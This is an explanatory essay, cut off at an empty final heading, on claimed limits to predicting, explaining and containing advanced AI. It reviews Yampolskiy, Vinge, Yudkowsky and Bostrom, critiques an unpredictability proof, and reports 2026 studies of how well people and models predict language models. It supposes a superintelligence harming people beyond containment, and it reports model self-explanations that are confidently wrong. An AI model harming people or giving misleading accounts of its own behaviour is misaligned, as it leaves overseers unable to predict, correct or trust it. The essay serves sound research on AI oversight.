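# Unknowability, Cognitive Uncontainability and Unexplainability: Claimed Limits on Understanding Advanced AI

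## What the claims are and where they come from

Several writers on artificial intelligence have argued that people could never fully predict, understand or contain a machine much more capable than themselves. The arguments come mostly from AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm. They draw on mathematical logic, the theory of computation and, in one case, the problems a science-fiction writer faced in writing. Whether they are right matters to anyone who hopes to test, audit or confine a powerful system.

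The claims are easy to confuse because they go by half a dozen long, similar names. Each gives a negative answer to a different question. Suppose the owner of a large warehouse puts a very capable AI in charge of its heating, lighting and machinery and tells it to cut the electricity bill. She might ask any of the following questions.

| Question | Name of the claim | The claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
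| What will it do? | Unpredictability | Nobody can say, precisely and every time, which actions the AI will take, even knowing its goal. |
| What will come of it? | Unknowability | Nobody can know what will follow the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. |
| Could we have thought of it? | Cognitive uncontainability | The people watching cannot hold all of the AI's possible strategies in mind. |
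| Why did it do that? | Unexplainability | For some decisions, no explanation is both fully accurate and comprehensible. |
| Could we follow the reason? | Incomprehensibility | For some decisions, no human could completely understand any fully accurate explanation. |
| Can we stop it doing harm? | Uncontainability | Nobody can reliably keep the AI from harming people by spotting the danger in advance. |

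Answering one question doesn't necessarily answer another. For example, the owner could learn exactly what the AI did from a log of every switch it threw and still have no idea why it did it.

The definitions are also narrower than the names suggest. Roman Yampolskiy's *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) defines unpredictability as people's inability to predict "precisely and consistently" which specific actions an intelligent system will take to reach its objectives, even if they know its terminal goals (those it pursues for their own sake). It adds that statistical forecasts may still beat chance. Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) makes a broader claim, about the whole course of events after greater-than-human intelligence arrives rather than the actions of one system. It describes that arrival as a point at which people must throw out their existing models of the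 world.

An agent is cognitively uncontainable to an observer in a particular domain when the observer cannot imagine everything the agent might do there. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, gives the example of a powerful chess program playing a novice, who cannot imagine everything the program might do on the board but knows it will not reach out and upset the pieces. Yudkowsky uses the term strong cognitive uncontainability for an agent that can use facts the observer doesn't know, so that the observer would not recognise its winning strategy even if shown it beforehand.

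*Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) defines both terms in its title. Both definitions apply only to "certain decisions" and require an explanation to be 100% accurate. Unexplainability is a limit on what anyone can offer as an explanation, while incomprehensibility is a limit on what a human listener can understand.

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) defines uncontainability to mean that people cannot prevent a superintelligence from harming them, if it chooses to, by recognising its intent ahead of time. The term is unfortunately similar to "cognitive uncontainability". Containment in the ordinary sense means keeping an AI from acting harmfully on the outside world, whereas cognitive containment means holding its strategies in one's own mind. The survey also lists a broader claim, uncontrollability, which is that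 humanity cannot both benefit from a superior intelligence and remain safely in control of it.

### Superintelligence, domains and strategies

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that outperforms the best humans in practically every field. Vinge quotes the statistician I. J. Good, who in the 1960s described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. The definition on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles to which Yudkowsky contributed, makes an exception for simple games such as tic-tac-toe. Nobody can beat a human who plays tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a superintelligence need only play it perfectly too, but it must be strongly superhuman elsewhere. The version of that page on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, also includes the caveat that a superintelligence would presumably be neither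 all-knowing nor infinitely fast.

Vinge called a human-like mind that only runs faster "weakly superhuman" and used "strong superhumanity" for a mind that differs in more than speed. He admitted that it was hard to say precisely what the strong kind would be like. To illustrate the difference, he imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight.

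A domain is an area of activity with its own rules and options, such as chess, Go or driving a car. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* calls all of reality the "real-world domain". A superintelligence would differ from existing game programs by being superhuman in practically all domains instead of one. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that Yampolskiy and Yudkowsky both use as an example, was superhuman at chess and had no other significant abilities.

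A strategy is a course of action an agent could take within a domain to reach a goal. In chess it might be a plan of attack. For the AI in the warehouse it might be to chill the cold store at night, when power is cheap. The available strategies depend on how the domain is defined, and tic-tac-toe is again the standard example. Under the rules, a player can do little more than choose among nine squares, but a real-world game with an opponent sitting at a table offers many more options. Arbital's page on superintelligence mentions sabotaging the other player.

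### Impossibility results

Yampolskiy presents unpredictability, unexplainability and incomprehensibility as impossibility results. Brcic and Yampolskiy describe an impossibility theorem as a demonstration that nobody can solve a particular problem as the claim describes it, or a particular set of problems in general. In AI safety, the label also covers arguments that are not formal proofs.

The phrase "as the claim describes it" matters because a limit may not apply once the problem is described differently. For instance, the "no free lunch" theorems show that all learning methods perform equally well on average if every possible learning problem is equally likely. If the problems are instead assumed to have some structure, some methods do better than others. The theorems remain true, but they do not apply to the new problem.

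Reading such results properly requires two distinctions. One is between "no method works for every case" and "no case has a solution". File compression is an example of the former. A zip program makes a file smaller and later restores it exactly, but no such program can shrink every file. There are eight files that are three bits long (a bit is a single 0 or 1), but only seven shorter files: the empty one, two of one bit and four of two bits. A program that shrank all eight would have to turn at least two of them into the same shorter file, and it could not then restore both. The same argument applies to files of any length. Zip programs still do well on the documents and spreadsheets people actually keep, because those contain a lot of repetition.

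By comparison, splitting an odd number of coins into two equal piles is impossible in every case, whether there are seven coins or seven thousand and one.

Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no problem undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. It is still easy to tell whether many individual programs will stop.

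The other distinction is between what is impossible in principle and what is impossible with the time and memory that people have. If someone rolls a red die and a blue die out of sight and announces only that they add up to seven, nobody can work out what the red die shows, even with a faster computer, because it could still be any number from one to six. A combination lock illustrates the second kind of impossibility. With four dials it has 10,000 settings, and a thief who tries one a second will open it in under three hours. With twenty dials the same method still works in principle, but it could take about three trillion years.

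The two distinctions are independent. The dice puzzle is impossible in principle for some totals and trivial for others. If the dice add up to two, for example, anyone can tell that the red one shows one.

Brcic and Yampolskiy use the word "intractability" for limits that come from a shortage of resources. Some of these arise because the work grows too fast as the problem gets bigger, and some because physics restricts what any computer can do. Others are "human-centered" and arise because people's finite capacities restrict what they can explain and comprehend. They remark that these human-centered limits do not seem to be well researched or measured. This gap matters because much of the subject is about what humans can and cannot follow.

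Unexplainability is a claim about some decisions, and Yampolskiy says that simple AIs in restricted domains, such as tic-tac-toe players, are both explainable and comprehensible. He also says that some decisions of a superintelligence will never be explainable "even in principle", so he is claiming more than practical difficulty. Because unpredictability is defined as an inability to predict "consistently", a forecaster who called nine moves out of ten correctly would not refute the claim.

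### From 1960 to 2024

The earliest text that later writers quote is Norbert Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), which discusses checkers and the speed of machines. Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, adapted it for the journal *Science* from a lecture he had given in Chicago in December 1959. He had also written *Cybernetics*, a book on control and communication in organisms and machines. The line people remember appears under the article's title: "As machines learn they may develop unforeseen strategies at rates that baffle their programmers."

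His evidence was a checkers program that learned. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could defeat its programmer, and its opponents reported tactics they had not foreseen. The limit Wiener described is of the combination-lock kind. He thought people might well be able to understand any machine they built eventually, but he worried that they might do so only after the machine had finished its task and done the damage.

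Vinge, a novelist and mathematician at San Diego State University, took up the theme in an essay he presented at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored on 30 and 31 March 1993. He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event the Singularity. He suggested that science-fiction writers had felt its effects first, because their attempts to extrapolate technology now ended in "the unknowable".

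Vinge had met the problem himself much earlier. *Vingean uncertainty*, an Arbital page now on the discussion site LessWrong, opens with his recollection of trying to write something like a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

These ideas gained technical names in 2015. Yudkowsky's page on cognitive uncontainability is dated 1 July 2015 and was last revised on 16 December. Related pages name two more ideas after Vinge. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one in domains too complicated for perfect play. "Vingean uncertainty" means being less sure of a capable agent's next action while being more sure of the outcome it will reach. The strong form of uncontainability has its own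 page, *strong uncontainability*, with a copy on LessWrong. Yampolskiy connects these terms with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, and its work on systems that safely improve themselves.

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, followed with two papers in 2019, on 29 May and 20 June. He put Wiener's line at the head of the first. In that paper he gives "unknowability", citing Vinge's essay, and "cognitive uncontainability", citing the Arbital page, as other names for unpredictability, with one definition for all three. He then says that the idea is related to unexplainability and incomprehensibility but is not the same as either, and he repeats the point in a footnote to the June paper. Vinge was writing about a whole future and Yudkowsky about a space of strategies. Listing their terms together does not establish that either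 idea is the same as being unable to predict an agent's actions.

Two years later, Yampolskiy and Mario Brcic, of the University of Zagreb, surveyed these claims alongside several dozen others. Their survey draws on logic, physics, economics and voting theory as well as AI, and lists whether each result has a proof. The claims then reached a wider public through Yampolskiy's book *AI Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024). The book keeps the separation he made in 2019, with one chapter on unpredictability and the next on both unexplainability and incomprehensibility. Uncontrollability comes three chapters later. No chapter title mentions unknowability or cognitive uncontainability.

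## Whether a smarter agent's actions can be predicted

The argument that people cannot predict a smarter agent usually uses the example of Deep Blue, the chess program that defeated world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If a weak player could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move at every turn, she could make the same moves against Kasparov and play at least as well as Deep Blue. Since she can't play that well, she can't predict every move.

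Arbital argues for Vinge's principle, which holds that a less intelligent agent cannot predict a more intelligent one's exact moves where perfect play is out of reach. Tic-tac-toe is exempt because even a child can learn to play it perfectly. Yampolskiy (2020) adds in *On Controllability of AI* that people can check a fixed tic-tac-toe program completely by reading its source code. The principle doesn't rule out predicting results, so one can be sure that Deep Blue will beat a beginner without knowing which moves it will make.

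Someone who writes a chess program that plays better than she does cannot predict its exact moves, at least "without machine aid", as Arbital puts it. Similarly, an AI that designs its successor or rewrites its own code must approve the new design without knowing exactly what the successor will observe, think or do. It therefore has to reason about everything the successor might do instead of checking particular actions.

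The copying argument only works if the predictions cover new situations. Someone who had memorised all of Deep Blue's moves from the 1997 match could still lose to a club player, because the game would soon reach a position that hadn't come up in the match. To play as well as Deep Blue, she would need to predict its moves in those positions too.

### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy extends the argument from chess to superintelligence in general and presents it as a proof by contradiction. His version takes up a few sentences. With its steps separated, it runs as follows:

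1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Anyone who can predict an agent's decisions can make the same decisions.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions as an agent is as smart as that agent.
4. The person is therefore as smart as the superintelligence.
5. By definition, a superintelligence is smarter than any person.
6. Steps 4 and 5 contradict each other, so the supposition in step 1 is false.

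The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Yampolskiy also mentions results from the theory of computation, such as Rice's theorem and computational irreducibility, but this proof doesn't use them. The proof depends on what "predict" and "smart" mean.

Someone who can predict a decision may still be unable to make it in time. A person who needs a week to work out what a program will do in the next second cannot make that decision when it is due. A commenter on the Arbital page raises an extreme case, asking whether someone could predict Deep Blue's exact moves by working through all its computations on paper. In principle, someone could, even without understanding chess. If a program takes a billion simple steps to choose a move, a person who does one step a second without sleeping will have the answer in about 32 years.

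The commenter admits that this would take an unfeasible amount of time, but the objection still exposes a gap in the proof. If the person with the pencil counts as predicting Deep Blue, then people can predict a better chess player. One could reply that she is as smart as Deep Blue, but then Deep Blue was only ever faster than people, not smarter, which is the view the commenter leans towards. The proof therefore needs a time limit, which makes it a claim about what people can do in the time they have. The combination lock has the same kind of limit, since anyone could open it eventually.

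Working by hand also requires the program's code and all of its inputs, and it only works if the program doesn't rely on chance. A chess program's main input is the position on the board. An AI acting in the world would respond to whatever its sensors picked up, and nobody could write most of that down in advance.

Machine help causes a similar problem. Someone with a second copy of Deep Blue could predict its likely move by giving the copy the same position and thinking time. She and the copy together would play as well as Deep Blue, though she would be no better a player herself. To exclude this case, the proof would have to define a superintelligence as smarter than any person with any tools. No system could meet that definition, because the tools might include a copy of the system. The proof must therefore be about unaided people, as it is in Arbital's wording.

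A person can also predict an agent by being told what it will do. A cheat at a chess tournament, with an earpiece and an accomplice running a strong program, knows the program's next move and plays it. He makes the same decisions as the program even though he is much worse at chess. This is a counterexample to the third step of the proof, unless the predictions have to come from the person's own reasoning. So the proof doesn't rule out an AI that truthfully announces each action before taking it. People of ordinary ability could predict such an AI, as long as the announcements were short enough to follow.

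In the proof, "smarter" could mean better at every decision or better overall. If it means better at every decision, the proof implies that nobody could predict any of a superintelligence's decisions, because anyone who predicted one correctly would have matched it on that decision. This is too strong, since a beginner can predict a grandmaster's move when only one is legal. If "smarter" means better overall, a person could predict nine decisions in ten without contradiction, because the tenth may account for the whole difference in ability. The proof then rules out only predicting every decision, which would make the person as good as the superintelligence.

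Yampolskiy has since acknowledged part of this. In their survey, Brcic and Yampolskiy say the proof depends on an unstated definition of superhuman intelligence. Their table of results marks it as proven but not rigorous, with the note "definition of superhuman?". They also say the form of the proof does not rule out occasional predictions that are imperfect but precise enough. *On Controllability of AI* quotes Yudkowsky's distinction between "impossible" as a mathematical proof from specified axioms and as "I can't see any way to do that." The unpredictability proof is meant to be the first kind, but its most important axiom is unspecified.

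*Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* tries to improve on the earlier arguments, which it calls "brief and rather informal". It starts from the premise that an agent needs a good model of a complex environment, meaning an internal way of predicting what will happen, to act well there. More intelligent agents have better models. Predicting what an agent will do requires capturing its present state, its model, its estimate of how valuable different outcomes are, and the resulting policy (the rule for choosing actions). The essay concludes that a less intelligent agent cannot use its own, worse model to reproduce the better one.

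An advantage of this version is that it also applies to systems short of superintelligence, because prediction gets harder by degrees. According to the essay, a weaker agent could conceivably make up for its worse model with simpler or faster computation, but this is implausible in practice because complex environments also reward speed and simplicity, and artificial neural networks are already much faster than people.

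I doubt that a worse model of the world must mean worse predictions of the agent, however.

A passenger who knows one route to the station can predict every turn the taxi driver will take, even though the driver knows the city far better. The driver's knowledge makes her easier to predict, since a driver who didn't know the way might turn anywhere. The passenger may be wrong, though, if her decision depends on something he doesn't know, such as a road closure.

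Some limits on prediction apply even when the agent is no smarter than the forecaster. Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey lists a proven result that nobody can predict perfectly rational players in games where the players are unsure of their opponents' payoffs. This is because each player's decisions influence the opponent's behaviour, which in turn affects the player's own decisions. Tighter assumptions can make the players predictable. The survey also reports that no computer can perfectly forecast an economy if the people in it know the computer's forecasting program. These limits are a reason to expect some unpredictable behaviour from AI, but they don't show that superior intelligence is the cause.

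### All decisions or most decisions

The journal version of Yampolskiy's paper is subtitled "On the Impossibility of Accurately Predicting All Actions of a Smarter Agent", which states its scope accurately. Predicting all of an agent's actions is much harder than predicting any one of them. Suppose a forecaster predicts each of a program's moves with 95% accuracy, and her errors are independent. She gets two moves wrong in an average 40-move game, and her chance of predicting the whole game is 0.95^40, or about 13%. To have an even chance of predicting the whole game, she would need about 98.3% accuracy on each move. Longer sequences are harder still. Even with 99.9% accuracy on each decision, she would predict a thousand in a row only about 37% of the time.

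Real chess moves are not independent in this way. *Scoping the Mind With Turing's Chess Machine*, a set of slides from the University at Buffalo, models how often a player's moves agree with a computer's, based on the player's rating and how the move compares in value with the alternatives. A match on a move that clearly stands out means much less than a match among many nearly equal moves. A forecaster's mistakes would presumably cluster in positions where no move stands out.

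With the same 95% accuracy, she could therefore predict very different numbers of whole games. If she gets two hard moves wrong in every game, she never predicts a whole game. If she instead gets every move wrong in one game out of twenty and every move right in the rest, she predicts 95% of whole games.

It also matters which decisions she gets wrong. A mistake is harmless if she predicts one of two equally good moves and the program picks the other. But a stronger player's advantage must come from moves that a weaker player wouldn't have chosen, and these are the ones a weaker forecaster is likely to miss. The warehouse AI's owner might expect it to dim the lights every night and be right 99.7% of the time, yet fail to predict the one night a year when it switches off the sprinkler pumps.

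Brcic and Yampolskiy ask how much predictability, short of perfection, is enough. The proof cannot settle this question because it does not distinguish a forecaster who makes one mistake in a million decisions from one who is always wrong.

### Bayesian surprise

Yampolskiy does propose a way to measure the amount of unpredictability. Bayesian surprise is the difference between an observer's beliefs before and after seeing something happen. The usual formula is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If *p* is the observer's earlier probability for each hypothesis and *q* is her later one, then

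surprise = the sum, over all hypotheses, of *q* × log₂(*q*/*p*).

Surprise is measured in bits. An observer who starts at 50/50 between two hypotheses and becomes certain of one has a surprise of one bit.

Suppose the warehouse owner considers two hypotheses equally likely: the AI runs the chillers when power is cheap, or it runs them when the building is warm. She sees them start on a cold night and now gives the cheap-power hypothesis a probability of 90% and the other 10%. The first hypothesis contributes 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.763, and the second contributes 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ −0.232. Her surprise is the sum, about 0.53 bits.

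This doesn't measure how well she predicted the action. Suppose the cheap-power hypothesis gave the chillers a 90% chance of starting that night and the other gave them 10%, so on average she gave it a 50% chance. If she had also tried to predict the exact minute and temperature setting, the chances might have been 0.9% and 0.1%, and she would have given what happened only a 0.5% chance. Her belief would still move to 90/10, because one hypothesis made the event nine times as likely as the other, and her surprise would still be 0.53 bits.

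An observer can even have no Bayesian surprise and still be unable to reliably predict what happens next. If she is certain that a machine is rolling a fair die, no roll will change her beliefs about the machine, but she will guess only about one roll in six correctly.

A better measure for this purpose would be the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the action itself, which is one bit in the first chiller case and about 7.6 bits in the second. This still wouldn't separate intelligence from noise, since a random number generator would also score highly. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's remark that the unpredictability of intelligence is "not at all like noise or randomness", but neither measure captures that difference. The proof is about whether perfect prediction is possible and doesn't quantify surprise.

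Yampolskiy also suggests a rule of thumb that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the agent. An example from Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* makes this doubtful. Yudkowsky says he is too weak a chess player to tell Kasparov from a lesser grandmaster. He can only guess the best move, so he would make the same prediction for either of them, and there is no obvious reason why his errors should grow in proportion to the gap between him and the player.

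### How well people and models predict a model

Researchers have begun to measure the simulatability of language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines simulatability as the degree to which someone can correctly predict a model's outputs when given its explanations. In forward simulation, the predictor sees a new input and an explanation. In counterfactual simulation, the predictor sees the model's answer to one question and predicts how the model would answer an altered version.

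People are rather bad at predicting an AI model's answers. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 volunteers a question and the answer given by GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, then asked them to predict its yes/no answer to a follow-up question. For example, "Do all birds fly?" might be followed by "Do some birds fly?" The volunteers were right 61.4% of the time across 700 follow-up questions, where tossing a coin would give about 50%. They got 82% right when the follow-up only changed a word like "all" or "some", but 36% when it changed an assumption behind the original question.

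These were short factual questions, and GPT-4 was not smarter than people in general, so the volunteers' mistakes probably had little to do with superior intelligence. A system can be hard to predict simply because it works differently from the person predicting it.

Other models do better, though on a different test. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had five language models predict the answers of 18 others. The questions came from seven datasets and asked things such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon leave a company. A predictor saw one case and the model's answer, then predicted the model's answer to another real case that differed in at most two details. Over 7,000 such pairs, the predictors were right between 64% and 75% of the time, depending on the model they were predicting. The best predictor, Gemini 3 Flash,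 averaged 79.4%, and the worst averaged 65%. All five predictors too often expected an answer to change when it didn't.

The models answer partly at random, so even a predictor who always knew the most likely answer would make mistakes on this test. The researchers asked two of the models the same questions repeatedly and calculated that such a predictor would score roughly 94% on one and 97% on the other. Chance therefore accounts for some of the errors, but not most of them.

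The results also allow a rough check on whether more capable models are harder to predict. This table shows the five predictors' average accuracy for a smaller and a larger model from each family.

| Family (developer) | Smaller model | Accuracy | Larger model | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 0.6B | 65.7% | 32B | 71.2% |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | 1B | 63.8% | 27B | 71.0% |
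| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | GPT-5 nano | 69.5% | GPT-5.2 | 72.5% |
| Claude 4.5 (Anthropic) | Haiku | 72.0% | Opus | 74.0% |
| Gemini 3 (Google) | Flash | 74.6% | Pro | 71.6% |

In four of the five families, the larger model was easier to predict, contrary to Yampolskiy's rule of thumb. Some of the differences are small, though. These yes/no questions also leave little room for answers that a weaker model would miss, so they don't test Vinge's principle, which concerns domains where the stronger agent can do something the weaker one wouldn't think of.

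*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern using a statistical method instead of a person or another model. The method uses some of a language model's responses, such as its probability estimates, to predict decisions that were not in the method's data. For highly capable models, it ordered outcomes correctly in 80% to 95% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in their decisions. For less capable models, its accuracy fell significantly when the data included no examples of the kind of decision being predicted. Yampolskiy's definition allows for this kind of better-than-chance forecasting.

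A model can help people predict its actions by explaining itself. In tests by Mayne and colleagues, explanations raised prediction accuracy to between 70% and 82%. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, which removed about a third of the errors. A model's own explanation helped slightly more than one from a different model that had given the same answer, so the explanations seem to contain some information that outsiders lack.

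But between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle against taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the sexes were reversed.

Hong and Roth's volunteers gained much less from explanations. Their accuracy rose by two percentage points, or 14 questions out of 700, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth point out that the sample was small, but a large rise in confidence with almost no rise in accuracy would be bad for anyone relying on explanations to oversee a system.

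The benefit also seems to depend on the type of question. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested predictions of unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts, using five predictors that ranged from a small Gemma model to Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Ordinary explanations from the two models under study didn't improve the predictions. Training the models to explain themselves helped the weak predictors but made the strong ones worse, because the trained models' confident, specific accounts of what would change their behaviour were often wrong.

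## Whether anything can be known about what a smarter agent will bring about

A chess beginner who cannot guess a single one of Deep Blue's moves still expects to lose to it. People might likewise be able to predict the results of a smarter agent's actions without being able to predict the actions. Vinge was pessimistic about this in a 1993 essay, writing that science-fiction writers had come to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set their most extravagant stories millions of years ahead, but now even an interplanetary civilisation seemed beyond what they could foresee.

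His main reason was speed. Natural selection tests a new design by letting creatures live or die. People can simulate the results of an idea in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought machines that ran such simulations even faster would make the future as different from the human past as people are from the lower animals. When he asked what would happen a month or two after the event, he said he could offer only analogies.

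This is an argument that the change will be large and quick, which doesn't make it unknowable. Searching more positions per second makes a chess program's moves harder to follow, but it also makes a win easier to predict.

### The story Vinge could not write

The essay drew on Vinge's experience as a writer. He never wrote the sequel to his 1966 story "Bookworm, Run!", which was to be about the first amplified human. John Campbell rejected his attempt at a similar story, saying that nobody could write it. Arbital's *Vinge's Law* quotes the moral Vinge drew, which was to keep superhuman characters offstage, or to show them as children or in disguise. Vinge added that a television series had avoided the problem by making its superman senile.

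All of these devices spare the author from having to invent superhuman thoughts. A novelist has to supply what a character says and plans, and Vinge's principle suggests that no author can do this for a character much smarter than himself. It is much easier to describe the results. Anyone can write that a character cured a disease and none of her doctors understood how, though it would make a poor story. Campbell's letter is therefore better evidence that people cannot invent a superior mind's actions than that they cannot foresee the consequences.

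### What the critics thought they could predict

Several people replied to Vinge in 1998, and Yampolskiy quotes two of them at length. One, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, doubted that the future would be unpredictable and gave examples of what he thought people could foresee.

He expected a superintelligence to colonise space in an expanding sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. At half the speed of light, the edge of the sphere would be 50 light years away after a century. This forecast is specific, but it assumes that the superintelligence has a goal that more space and matter would help it achieve.

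Bostrom also thought that if several independent agents were competing, economic rationality would make some of their behaviour predictable. The result about rational players in the previous section limits this, since nobody can perfectly predict players who are unsure of each other's payoffs. But economics can still help predict the overall pattern. For example, we can expect that two sellers of identical copper won't charge very different prices for long, even if we can't guess the terms of any one deal.

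Bostrom's most ambitious suggestion was to predict the future from the system's values. People will build the first superintelligence, so they should be able to influence what it values, and its technology would let it reshape the world to match. A forecaster could list the values that influential people are likely to hold at the time and work out which world would best satisfy each of them. Bostrom expected the real world to eventually become one of these.

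This depends on the builders giving the system the values they intended. And Bostrom admitted that even if people knew a superintelligence would maximise pleasure, they might not be able to work out what physical arrangement of the universe that required.

The other critic was Michael Nielsen, a quantum theorist. He pointed out that forecasts can be much less reliable than today's and still be useful, and he proposed starting by excluding whatever the laws of physics forbid. Relativity, for example, appears to rule out signalling faster than light. Physicists also showed in 1982 that no device, including any not yet invented, can copy an unknown quantum state. They used only facts about quantum mechanics that had been familiar since the 1920s.

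Vinge accepted this. He had once suggested that after the Singularity people might be able to attain any goal they could state and objectively measure, and he agreed that Nielsen had found clear exceptions. But in reply to another critic, he warned that some barriers people think immutable may only be misconceptions. Even if the physics is right, it rules out very few of the outcomes most people want to know about, since it allows both a future in which people flourish and one in which there are no people.

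### Insects, goldfish and Vinge's milder claim

Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) discussed the essay on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people interested in radical future technology. Hal Finney thought the popular comparison, in which superhuman minds are to people as people are to insects, proved less than it seemed to. A butterfly understands nothing about human society, but it avoids large animals, including people trying to catch it. Lice, fleas and cockroaches live off people very successfully. Insects predict people at the level of detail that matters to insects, and Finney concluded that people might likewise predict some simple things about superhuman minds.

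Insects, though, have instincts shaped by a very long history of living among large animals, during which the ones with bad instincts died. People would have no such history with a superintelligence. Even a cockroach's understanding of a kitchen, which usually works well, fails when somebody calls an exterminator.

The economist Robin Hanson objected to the comparison for a different reason. He argued that a creature with a human level of cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly. On this view, goldfish cannot understand people because, unlike people, they cannot think abstractly at all. Hanson also complained that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block that stopped clever people from thinking seriously about the future.

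Vinge said he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He restated his position as a milder claim, that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past", and thought this very credible. His intuition still favoured the strong form, but over the previous five or ten years he had found Hanson's view more and more plausible. He could imagine a superhuman whose conscious part was no deeper than a person's but whose "intuition" drew on vast amounts of information.

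Only the mild form is compatible with the rest of what Vinge wrote. In his original essay, he forecast that superhuman minds would communicate at variable bandwidths, some far higher than speech allows, and that they might copy and merge pieces of themselves. During the mailing-list debate he also ranked several futures by likelihood, which he would have had no basis for doing if he believed that nothing could be known. He put a very sudden takeoff first and no Singularity at all second, though he called such betting foolish.

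Vinge also agreed with another member of the list that a person who became superhuman would see a horizon rather than a wall, because she could foresee more as her intelligence grew. So even the strong claim is about observers whose intelligence stays the same. Yampolskiy's proof likewise works only for unaided people.

Foresight comes in degrees. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom accepts that predictions about technology and society are notoriously unreliable but calls it "misguided" to abandon prediction altogether.

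### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

The idea of Vingean uncertainty answers Vinge more precisely by explaining how someone can be ignorant of an agent's actions but confident about their outcome. The Arbital page on the subject rejects the view that people are "epistemically helpless" about smarter minds, and supports this by comparing two chess players.

Suppose a novice is playing Deep Blue, and before each of its turns she writes down a probability for every legal move. If there are twenty legal moves, she can simply give each of them 5%. Her probabilities will then be well calibrated, meaning the moves she calls 5% likely will happen 5% of the time.

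She could instead play RandomBlue, a machine that picks each move at random, using the probabilities on her list. Her prediction for the next move would be the same against either opponent, but she expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue, because RandomBlue is only playing her own guesses at random.

Her reaction to a surprising move also depends on which opponent she faces. Suppose her opponent gives up its queen, a move she had given a 2% probability. If the opponent is RandomBlue, this is good news for her, because it has randomly picked a move that she had good reason to think was bad. If the opponent is Deep Blue, she should expect to lose sooner than she had thought.

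This is because Deep Blue plays whichever move it rates highest. She thought the sacrifice was unlikely because it looked bad to her, but she now knows that Deep Blue rated it above every alternative. Her favourite move may be worse than she believed, but the sacrifice had to beat all the other moves too, so it is probably much better than it looked. RandomBlue doesn't rate moves, so she learns nothing from its choice about how good the sacrifice is.

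This only works while she trusts the program, and a surprising enough move is a reason to doubt it. Suppose she thinks there is a 1% chance that Deep Blue has a fault and is picking at random from twenty legal moves. A faulty program would make the sacrifice 5% of the time. If she thinks a working program would make it 2% of the time, the odds are about 40 to 1 that the move was deliberate. If she thinks a working program would make it only once in 10,000 times, the odds are about 5 to 1 that the program is faulty.

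### Why the two beliefs can differ

Someone can assign the same probabilities to two opponents' moves and still expect different results, even though the moves decide the result. For example, suppose the opponent has two moves left, with two options each time, and only one of the four possible sequences wins. The novice cannot tell which, so she gives every option 50%. RandomBlue will find the winning sequence one time in four, while Deep Blue, which can look two moves ahead, will find it every time.

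If she could search the four sequences herself, she would see which one wins. She knows that Deep Blue plays to win, so she would change her list to give a probability of 100% to each move in the winning sequence. RandomBlue draws its moves from her list, so it would then play the same moves as Deep Blue and also win.

The same is true of a whole game. The probability of a complete sequence of moves is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and the probability that the opponent wins is the sum over all the sequences that end in its victory. If she used the same list to calculate this for both opponents, she would find that they were equally likely to win. She would have to change either the list or her belief that Deep Blue will win. But there are far too many sequences for anyone to do the calculation, so she never discovers the conflict. Philosophers say that she lacks logical omniscience,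 the knowledge of every consequence of what she already knows.

Chess is a special case, however, because both players can see the whole board. When one party knows something the other doesn't, computing power isn't enough to predict what the better-informed party will do. Suppose a woman watches a friend who knows the code open a combination lock with four dials. She doesn't know the code, so she gives each digit a 10% chance on every dial. A machine that picked digits at random with those probabilities would open the lock about once in 10,000 tries, while her friend opens it at once. Even a perfect reasoner in her place would give each digit the same 10% chance whether the machine or the friend set the dials, but would expect the friend to succeed and the machine to fail. The page's explanation is right for chess, but a smarter agent in the real world could produce the same effect through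 what it knows as well as through how well it calculates.

### Knowing the goal and the competence

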